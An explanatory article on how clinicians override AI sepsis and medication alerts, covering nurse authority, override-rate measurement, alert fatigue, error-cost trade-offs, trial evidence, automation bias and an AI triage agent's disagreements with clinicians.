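An alert from TREWS, Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, opens a page with sections for a nursing assessment, an evaluation by the doctor or other prescriber, and treatment. The prescriber should confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Nurses can see the whole page, but they cannot order treatment from it.

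The page lists the measurements that went into the score and stars the most important ones. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital where the developers also made the system, TREWS, wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. This shortens the warning but gives the doctor something to verify at the bedside. The 20 doctors and nurses interviewed for the paper preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous rule-based alert, which had kept prompting one doctor to reorder the same blood test after he had said the patient did not have sepsis.

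Doctors do not need permission to dismiss a TREWS alert, and those interviewed said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with one. Some worried that regulators might later use such systems to standardise care, which would force doctors to treat patients they did not believe had sepsis.

### Melissa Beebe's blood test

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert indicating that one of her patients had sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review summarised her account in *Nurses vs. AI*. The patient had leukaemia, and Beebe was sure the algorithm had not allowed for it. But she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol when an alert appeared, that she would need a doctor's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong.

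She drew the blood, although this risked infection and might add to the patient's bill. The test was negative for sepsis. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It said that protocols such as drawing blood after an alert were recommended, not required, and that nurses did not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It also said that a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol did not make sense for a patient should use her judgement and contact the physician.

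In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees is supposed to speak to a doctor. Beebe understood this as asking permission, while the hospital described it as part of using her own judgement. On a busy shift the difference may not be obvious, because drawing the blood takes a few minutes and nobody will ask her to justify it. The negative test doesn't show that the protocol was unreasonable, because a hospital that wants to catch sepsis early has to test some patients who turn out not to have it.

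Beebe's nurses' union contract did let her challenge a whole system. Before UC Davis introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs in bone marrow transplant patients, she asked for a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders as a union representative. She told Scientific American, in *AI enters the exam room* (2026), that the device's alerts were vague and that nurses spotted the really sick patients sooner. After about a year the hospital decided against adopting it, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Researchers at Columbia University have tried to use what nurses notice early in a model called Concern, which treats more frequent checks and notes such as "seems off" as warning signs in themselves.

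### Adam Hart's refusal

Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. He told Scientific American that a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's system while he was still listening to the ambulance crew's report. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses on the shift, told him to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

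Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, and he warned that the usual amount could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused. A doctor who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Its spokesperson described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

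The alert may have been correct. The magazine does not report whether the woman had sepsis, but she was ill enough to need urgent attention. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. A more accurate model might have flagged her just as quickly, and the charge nurse would have given the same instruction. Hart had no power to order a different treatment, and it was luck that the doctor was within earshot.

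### Protocols, quality targets and rank

Both hospitals described their software as advisory, which was true in a narrow sense because any obligation to act came from the hospital's rules and staff. Hospitals vary in how much they require of staff after an alert.

The least demanding rule requires staff to check the patient after an alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that staff there must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, though he estimated that about half were false. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with the care team. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where an alert to the nurse leads to a short meeting of the clinicians, called a sepsis huddle. A false alarm under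 rules like these mostly takes up staff time, but it can injure the patient if the rule is to give fluids on the alert alone.

Hospitals also face outside pressure from SEP-1, a quality measure that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, uses to check how they treat sepsis. In a 2024 training session, the Quality Reporting Center told hospitals that staff must start the infusion within the specified time and complete the target volume to meet the fluid requirement. Meeting that target could harm a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor explained in ICD10monitor's *SEP-1 Adapts to Volume Concerns* that staff could tell such patients about the danger and let them refuse the fluids, since a refusal excluded them from the measure.

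Since January 2022, clinicians have been able to give less fluid if a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant documents a specific reason. A registered nurse like Hart can be right that a dialysis catheter is a reason to give less fluid, but the hospital will still miss the target unless one of those clinicians documents it.

Even where no rule mentions rank, it limits who can override an alert, because a nurse usually cannot order the alternative treatment and has to persuade someone who can. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of those nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the AI, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to. The survey is weak evidence of how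 common the problem is, because the union has campaigned against these tools and the question also covered staffing decisions. But it suggests that many nurses believe they have less authority than hospitals say they do.

Doctors feel some of this pressure too. When Sepsis Watch began, some worried that they could be sued if they decided against treatment after a call and the patient then developed sepsis. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often give nurses untested tools without saying who is responsible when a tool is wrong. Staff who expect to be blamed for ignoring an alert, but not for following it, have a good reason to follow it.

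### The case for binding protocols

Hospitals adopted sepsis protocols because relying on individual judgement worked badly. Treatment bundles are associated with lower mortality, yet only 49% of patients in American hospitals received appropriate sepsis care, according to figures cited by Sandhu and colleagues. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Few doctors would choose to wait given that figure, although delay may not explain the whole increase, because patients treated late may differ in other ways from those treated early.

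An alert can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews a randomised trial at one centre in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine-learned alert got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, against about 60% with usual care. These figures don't show whether faster treatment of this kind saves lives.

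Binding rules can also strengthen a nurse's position. A junior nurse who is worried about a patient at night may hesitate to wake a senior doctor, and the doctor may tell her to wait if she does. If the patient has a NEWS2 score of 7, she has to call and a team has to come. The rule limits the doctor's discretion as well as hers. Duke's nurses had no such rule, and one said that telling an emergency physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well".

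These arguments support requiring a quick examination more strongly than they support fixing the treatment in advance, because the examination may reveal something the algorithm did not take into account. NICE's wording on fluids allows for this. If Hart had been working under it, the dialysis catheter could have been grounds for withholding fluids within the protocol, although he and the charge nurse might still have disagreed about who was entitled to decide.

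## How often clinicians override alerts and what the rate shows

Most disagreements with an alert are less memorable than Adam Hart's or Melissa Beebe's. The clinician usually closes the alert, or never opens it, and carries on. Researchers report these disagreements as an override rate, the share of an algorithm's outputs that staff set aside. Published rates for hospital alerts range from about 6% to 99%, partly because researchers count different things.

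### Choosing the fraction

The denominator of an override rate is the number of outputs, and the numerator is the number that staff set aside. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, studied five hospitals that used the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, which asks a doctor or other prescriber to say whether the patient has sepsis. Over two years, the system flagged 31,591 hospital visits. Prescribers entered an evaluation for 28,243 of them and confirmed sepsis in 10,644. Those counts, with the timing of the evaluations, yield at least four override rates:

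| What counts as an override | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever entered an evaluation | All flagged visits | 11% |
| Nobody entered an evaluation within three hours | All flagged visits | 27% |
| A prescriber entered an evaluation but did not confirm sepsis | Evaluated visits | 62% |
| Nobody confirmed sepsis, for whatever reason | All flagged visits | 66% |

Both figures are correct, so a supporter of the system could cite the 11% and a critic the 66%. Even 11% may overstate neglect, because a doctor who saw the alert and treated the patient but didn't fill in the page is counted as having ignored it.

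The rate also depends on whether researchers count alerts or patients. Suppose a nurse dismisses nine alerts for one patient after examining him and acts on the only alert for another. Her override rate is 90% per alert and 50% per patient. Alerts can repeat this often in practice. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports 895 alerts for 406 patients in a children's intensive care unit over three months, and 925 alerts for 140 patients in the same months a year later.

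Staff can also act on an alert without agreeing with it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) found that 659 children admitted to one hospital in 2019 had a sepsis alert on admission. Doctors managed only 8% of them as sepsis cases, but staff took blood cultures from 80%, so most were tested for infection. Counting the other 92% as overrides would leave out this testing. The records do not show how many children would have been tested without the alert.

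The overrides in a hospital's own statistics can also include cases where the doctor responded to the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 60% of the time. In nearly nine out of ten of those overrides, the doctor chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". If they followed through, the alert had some effect in those cases.

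The way a prediction is displayed limits which overrides can be counted. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) contrasts pop-ups, which a clinician must acknowledge before continuing, with dashboard scores, which clinicians can check when they want. A pop-up produces a response every time, even if only a reflexive click. With a dashboard, a doctor who read the score and disagreed may leave the same record as one who never looked.

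### Medication alerts

Some of the largest counts are of medication alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug and warn of a problem such as an allergy or an unusual dose. A doctor who overrides one is carrying on with an existing plan, whereas a sepsis alert prompts staff to consider something they may not have been planning to do. Override rates for one kind of alert are therefore poor evidence about the other.

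*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analysed 102,887 medication alerts from 18 months in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital. Doctors overrode 63.8% of them. The alerts appeared as a line of text beside the order, and doctors did not have to respond, so the researchers inferred overrides from what the doctor then prescribed. For example, they counted a dose alert as overridden if the doctor left the dose unchanged. In a sample, this method agreed with a review of patient charts 95% of the time.

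Residents, who are doctors in training, overrode 64.2% of their alerts, fellows 61.1% and senior faculty 55.9%. Yoo and colleagues had expected experienced doctors to override more, since they supposedly already know the information in the alerts, and concluded that even senior doctors need the software's help. The evidence doesn't establish this, because faculty received fewer than 2% of the alerts and nobody checked whether their decisions were better than the residents'.

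Doctors also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the sickest patients (57.1%) than for the least sick (68.6%). Doctors may take more care with the sickest patients, or the alerts for them may more often be relevant.

Override rates vary widely even for one type of alert. The Seoul doctors overrode 52% of allergy alerts. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 alerts per patient. In more than half of the overrides, the clinician's reason included "will take precautions". A doctor can override an alert and still use the information in it, for example by giving an opioid that once made the patient itch and watching for itching.

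### Sepsis alerts and emergency triage

One of the lowest override rates for a sepsis alert comes from San Diego, where a deep-learning model called COMPOSER sends its warnings to nurses. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), nurses closed about 5.9% of the alerts without acknowledging them. In over half of cases, they answered that they would notify a doctor immediately. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. The 5.9% measures how often nurses gave no answer, so it would miss any nurse who thought an alert was wrong but still said they would call a doctor.

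*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same share for more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of that year. The figure is weak evidence because the AgileMD page promotes a competing tool, eCART, and does not define "acknowledged" in its comparison. Even if the figure is accurate, some of the other 87% could be repeat alerts about patients staff had already examined.

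Studies of emergency department triage often report agreement instead of overrides. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026) cites agreement of 76% to 92% between AI tools and expert nurses, which leaves disagreement in 8% to 24% of cases. Nurses who see a recommendation before deciding may follow it more often than that. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in three American emergency departments that shows the nurse a recommended level and the reasons for it. The nurse can choose another level. After the tool's introduction, nurses put 35% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 24%. The recommendations probably influenced them, but that change doesn't measure how often they disagreed with the tool.

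Disagreement also doesn't show who is right. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared nurses and two older chatbots with physicians' assessments of the same children. Nurses chose the same triage level as the physician in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. If the nurses had seen the chatbots' answers and kept to their own, the physicians' assessments would have shown their overrides of ChatGPT to be wrong more often than right and their overrides of Grok to be right more often than wrong, even though the nurses' judgements were the same in both comparisons.

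### A thousand patients

An override rate means little until one knows how many of the alerts were correct. The Michigan test of the first Epic model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, supplies the numbers for an example: 7% of patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% (the share of those patients flagged) and a specificity of about 83% (the share of the others not flagged). For 1,000 patients, this works out as follows:

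- 70 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, about 23.
- 930 patients do not have sepsis, and the model wrongly flags 17% of them, about 158.
- Of the 181 alerts, 23 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 23 ÷ 181, or about 13%.

A clinician who was always right would therefore override about 87% of the alerts. This figure excludes the 47 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, because there was no alert to override.

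Other clinicians could have the same rate, or one close to it, and do far worse:

| Invented clinician | Override rate | Correct alerts dismissed | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 87% | 0 of 23 | 0 of 158 |
| Dismisses 158 alerts at random | 87% | 20 of 23 | 20 of 158 |
| Dismisses every alert | 100% | 23 of 23 | 0 of 158 |
| Obeys every alert | 0% | 0 of 23 | 158 of 158 |

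A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell the first clinician from the second. She might also be pleased with the fourth, who sends 158 people for tests or treatment they do not need. A very low rate can mean the alerts are accurate, but it can also result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against better evidence, or from a rule that nurses need permission to override.

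The ideal override rate varies between alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments, so a clinician who was always right would override 94% of the alerts in one department and 46% in another.

Newer software still produces mostly false alerts. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic model at four health systems, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But each patient gets many scores, and only 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three Boston-area hospitals, using a version not adjusted to local patients. There were six false alerts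 for every correct one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions. A clinician who overrode every false alert and no correct ones would therefore have an override rate of about 86% by the first count and 96% by the second.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on what counts as correct. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (Yu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested a model on past records. Of the patients the model would have flagged, 11% met the criteria for sepsis, but 29% had a sepsis-related treatment, test or outcome, such as antibiotics, a culture or a move to intensive care, within 48 hours of the first alert. If an alert is only meant to make someone check the patient, 29% may be the fairer figure.

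### The reasons clinicians give

Chicago users of the Epic alert gave Owoyemi and colleagues several reasons for dismissing it, but only one, a conflict with their own assessment, was a disagreement about the diagnosis. The others concerned timing or whose patient it was. For example, a doctor who dismisses an alert because she ordered blood cultures an hour ago already suspects sepsis.

The interviewees also found the alert counterproductive after operations, when they could predict it would appear. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), hospital clinicians often cited sepsis pop-ups as an example of unhelpful alerts and said they rarely learned anything new from them. Medical trainees had similar complaints in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026).

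Some overridden alerts should not have appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check the medicines that a newly admitted patient takes at home. It appeared by mistake when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. That clinician can only dismiss it, which raises the override rate even though no one has made a clinical judgement.

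### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, to pay less attention to each one. It differs from correctly dismissing a false alert. If ten alerts in a day are all false, a nurse who checks every patient with equal care before dismissing them is not fatigued in this sense, but one who stops checking after the fifth is.

High override rates therefore cannot prove alert fatigue. Better evidence would be that staff respond less to similar alerts when they have recently received more of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports such evidence from Ancker and colleagues, who found that attention to each alert fell as the number of alerts per patient visit rose.

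Similarly, the TREWS study found that among patients with sepsis, prescribers were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A large number of new admissions had no clear effect, which suggests that the alerts themselves mattered and not just a busy shift. But prescribers who had recently answered an alert were about 22% more likely to evaluate the next one in time. Practice with the system may offset some of the alert fatigue, or prescribers who like the system may keep using it.

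Epic sepsis alerts rose by 43% as COVID-19 arrived, although hospitals had fewer patients, according to EHRIntelligence's *EHR Sepsis Alert Volume Raises Clinician Burden Concerns*. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, one of the researchers recalled that nurses there had found the number of alerts untenable, but said the study did not measure alert fatigue. In the Chicago interviews, all five people who saw the alert once a day or less liked it, compared with one of the five who saw it more often, though this is only weak evidence because it comes from ten people.

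Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by muting repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the model's accuracy on their measure from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come just before they became ill.

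### Reviewing the overrides

To find out whether staff or software is at fault, reviewers have to read a sample of patient records and judge whether each override was appropriate, given what the clinician could have known at the time. One academic medical centre, described in the 2025 review of medication alerts, was showing its staff 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. Retraining staff to obey these alerts would have made matters worse. The hospital instead withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

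When most alerts are false, even careless staff can have a high share of appropriate overrides. The invented clinician who dismisses alerts at random is right in 138 of 158 overrides, or 87%, but misses 20 of the 23 patients with sepsis. So reviewers also need to know what share of the correct alerts staff dismissed. They should check a sample of accepted alerts too, because a clinician who accepts every alert has no overrides to review.

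Researchers later applied a definition of sepsis to the patients' records, and by that definition about 88% of the dismissals of TREWS alerts were right. Prescribers did not confirm sepsis in 29% of the evaluated patients who met the definition, roughly 2,200 people, and did confirm it in about 5,250 who did not. Not all of these were mistakes, because prescribers had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later.

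Even a clearly wrong dismissal may not be the clinician's fault alone. Prescribers were more likely to dismiss a correct TREWS alert when the patient lacked typical signs of sepsis. Such dismissals were also more likely between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Henry and colleagues suggested teaching staff about unusual forms of sepsis and providing extra support at the busiest hours. Only telling doctors to dismiss fewer alerts would not give the night shift more time.

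## When overriding helps patients and when it harms them

A reviewer needs to know how much harm the wrong overrides did, as well as which ones were wrong. Needless antibiotics usually harm a patient less than untreated sepsis does, so a clinician can be right to act on an alert that she thinks is probably false.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an alert is false. Acting on a false alert costs F, which includes needless tests, side effects and staff time. Overriding a correct alert costs M, the harm from treating sepsis late or missing it altogether. On average, acting costs pF and overriding costs (1 − p)M, so overriding is right when

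pF > (1 − p)M, which is the same as p > M ÷ (M + F).

If a missed case of sepsis is 20 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, overriding an alert and withholding treatment does less harm on average only when the probability that the patient does not have sepsis exceeds 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. The 20 is an assumption, and a different ratio would change the threshold.

Suppose three nurses each receive the same 100 sepsis alerts, 87 of them false, which was the rate for the first Epic model at Michigan. The first nurse acts on every alert, and the second overrides them all. The third gives each patient pain relief and overrides the alert only if the pulse then settles, which happens with 52 of the 87 false alerts and one of the 13 correct ones.

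| Nurse | Unneeded treatments | Missed sepsis | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alert | 87 | 0 | 87F |
| Overrides every alert | 0 | 13 | 260F |
| Overrides if the pulse settles | 35 | 1 | 55F |

The nurse who overrides every alert is right 87 times out of 100 but does three times as much harm as the nurse who obeys every alert. The nurse who checks the pulse first does best, because 98% of the patients whose pulse settled do not have sepsis, which is above the 95% threshold for overriding. With these numbers, a clinician's observation justifies an override only if it is at least three times as common among flagged patients without sepsis as among those with it.

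The observation also has to be something the model did not already take into account. A nurse who overrides an alert because the patient's temperature is normal may be counting the temperature twice, since the model probably used it too. Melissa Beebe's reason met this condition if she was right that the algorithm had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia.

F and M depend on the patient and on what the protocol requires. If an alert requires only a quick look at the patient, F is a few minutes of a nurse's time and an override is rarely worth the risk, although the minutes add up when alerts are frequent. In Adam Hart's case, the fluids could have harmed the woman whether or not she had sepsis. That raises F and lowers M, perhaps enough that he was right to refuse even if the alert was probably correct. M is close to zero when a doctor closes an alert because she started antibiotics an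 hour ago.

### Patients whose alerts doctors confirmed promptly

Adams and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how slow responses to alerts affect patients, in a study of five hospitals that had introduced the TREWS sepsis alert. The system monitored 590,736 patients, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, and the analysis covered 6,877 who had sepsis and whom the alert identified before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a prescriber confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of about 19%.

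The study cannot prove that prompt confirmation saved those lives, because nobody assigned it at random. Doctors confirm sepsis faster when its signs are typical, and patients with unusual signs may be more likely to die for other reasons. A doctor who answers alerts quickly may also be more attentive in general, or have a quieter shift. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences.

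The comparison also leaves out half of the cost condition. Every patient in it had sepsis, so failing to confirm the alert was always a mistake, at least in hindsight. It does not include people without sepsis who were treated because of an alert.

Even so, the result gives a rough idea of M. If the slower response caused the whole difference, overriding 100 alerts like Michigan's, 13 of them correct, would lead to about 0.4 extra deaths. Acting on all of them would be worse only if unneeded treatment killed more than about one patient in 200, or did an equivalent amount of lesser harm. A blood test is far less harmful than that, but large volumes of fluid might reach that level in patients with failing hearts or kidneys.

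### Hospitals with and without alerts

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies, with 19,580 patients in total, that compared treatment with and without an alert system. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the relative risk of dying with an alert system was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Since about 14% of patients died overall, that is roughly three fewer deaths per 100 patients. For electronic alerts alone, the relative risk was 0.78. Admissions to intensive care did not change significantly.

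Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial. Many of the others compared a hospital before and after it introduced alerts, often along with new training or treatment rules, so mortality might have fallen without the software. Alerts can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases of sepsis, which lowers mortality among diagnosed patients even if no lives are saved.

Randomised trials deal with some of these problems. The newest, reported in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), used a large language model to measure in near real time whether care met SEP-1, the Medicare quality measure. It did not test a bedside alert. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the AI and 70.1% without it, among physicians who treated 301 patients. ICU admissions and deaths within 30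 days did not differ significantly. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, but higher compliance with a protocol does not by itself show that more patients survive.

The most striking mortality result comes from Concern, the Columbia model that treats nurses' extra checks and worried notes as warning signs. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues published a cluster-randomised trial of it in April 2025, covering 60,893 hospital stays, which UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* discusses. Patients whose care teams received the model's warnings had a 35.6% lower risk of death than those under usual care, and their stays were 11.2% shorter. Concern warns of deterioration of any kind, so the trial is not evidence about sepsis alerts in particular. But it suggests that nurses notice things worth acting on, and a good override depends on such information.

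SCREEN, a trial by Arabi and colleagues (2025), is the largest randomised test of a sepsis alert. According to Critical Care Reviews, five Saudi hospitals ran the same alert on all participating wards from October 2019 to July 2021. The alert ran silently at first, and wards switched to visible alerts in random order. It was triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

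Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards without them. After adjustment for the time period and for differences between wards, the relative risk of death with alerts was 0.85, a clear benefit. The unadjusted and adjusted figures differ partly because more wards had alerts later in the trial, when COVID-19 was more common. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19, against 5.2% of the others. Adjustment is the right method, but the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

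SCREEN also found possible harms. After adjustment, patients on alert wards had 30% higher odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment. Emergency calls for patients in collapse also rose. These outcomes were fairly rare, and new infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria fell. Still, possible harms like these belong in F, and studies that report only treatment times and deaths leave them out.

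Alerts led to faster treatment in two smaller randomised trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The second, the Thai trial described earlier, had 574 patients and found a smaller gain in speed. Neither trial was large enough to show whether alerts reduce deaths.

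Most recent studies without random assignment find that patients do better after hospitals introduce alerts. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that mortality among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after staff began receiving Epic Deterioration Index alerts. The researchers credited staff training and rapid-response teams as well as the alerts, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study of a staggered rollout, found that the adjusted risk of death among sepsis patients was 22% lower with the alert. But doctors did not escalate antibiotics significantly sooner, so it is unclear how the alert would have prevented deaths.

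*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, another Korean study, has the same weakness as the TREWS analysis. It compared flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with those who received neither. After adjustment, mortality was 35% lower in the first group. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert may never be reassessed and is then counted in the second group, which can raise that group's mortality. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the protocol for a planned randomised trial of a cardiac-arrest alert.

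None of the randomised trials tested whether overriding an alert helps patients. They all compared having a system with not having it, and staff in the alert groups could still use their judgement. In SCREEN, only 14% of patients with a visible alert received intravenous fluids within 12 hours. Any fall in deaths therefore includes the effect of departures from the suggested treatment. To measure that effect separately, researchers would have to randomise the rule about overriding, for example by letting nurses dismiss alerts freely on some wards and requiring a doctor's approval on others.

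### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads to the opposite error. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested for it by asking 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 76% when they saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, but fell to 62% when the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

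Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, this raised accuracy only to 64%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The images marked features unrelated to the diagnosis, so a careful reader could in principle have seen that something was wrong, but most clinicians evidently did not.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

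Newer experiments use large language models, which can give reasons for their answers. A 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave physicians a model's diagnoses of real patients and then let them answer again. When the model's response was biased, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. This evidence is limited because a physician who rightly ignores bad advice also keeps the same answer, and the estimates had extremely wide margins of error. The physicians rated the biased responses lower, so they seem to have noticed some of the problems.

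In 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on text descriptions of breast-imaging cases. More training again protected strongly against automation bias, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 20 residents. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. A sepsis alert that lists a raised lactate level is easier to check than a probability from a large model that gives no reasons.

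Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. Telling hospital staff to be more sceptical of AI may therefore stop them from accepting some harmful advice but also lead them to override some advice that would have helped patients. Which effect matters more depends on how often the tool is right and on the sizes of F and M.

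### An AI agent that was more cautious than clinicians

In the experiments with biased models, the researchers knew the right answer, but in practice a clinician and an AI system may disagree when nobody knows it. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in *From Days to Minutes* using Sentinel, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Patients with chronic illnesses measure their blood pressure, oxygen level or weight at home. Sentinel looks up each patient's history and rates the reading as an emergency, urgent, something to monitor or not an issue.

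Three clinicians from a panel of six doctors and nurse practitioners rated each of 500 past readings from 340 patients. At least two of the three agreed on 467 readings, and their shared rating served as the standard. Sentinel rated 105 of these readings (22.5%) as more urgent than the majority did and 38 (8.1%) as less urgent. It identified 23 of the 24 readings that the majority considered emergencies.

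Two doctors then reviewed the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was at least two levels higher. Before conferring, one doctor sided with the original majority in two cases and the other in one. After conferring, they found 11 of Sentinel's ratings justified. They called the other six debatable, meaning that the majority's rating had been too low but Sentinel's might have been too high.

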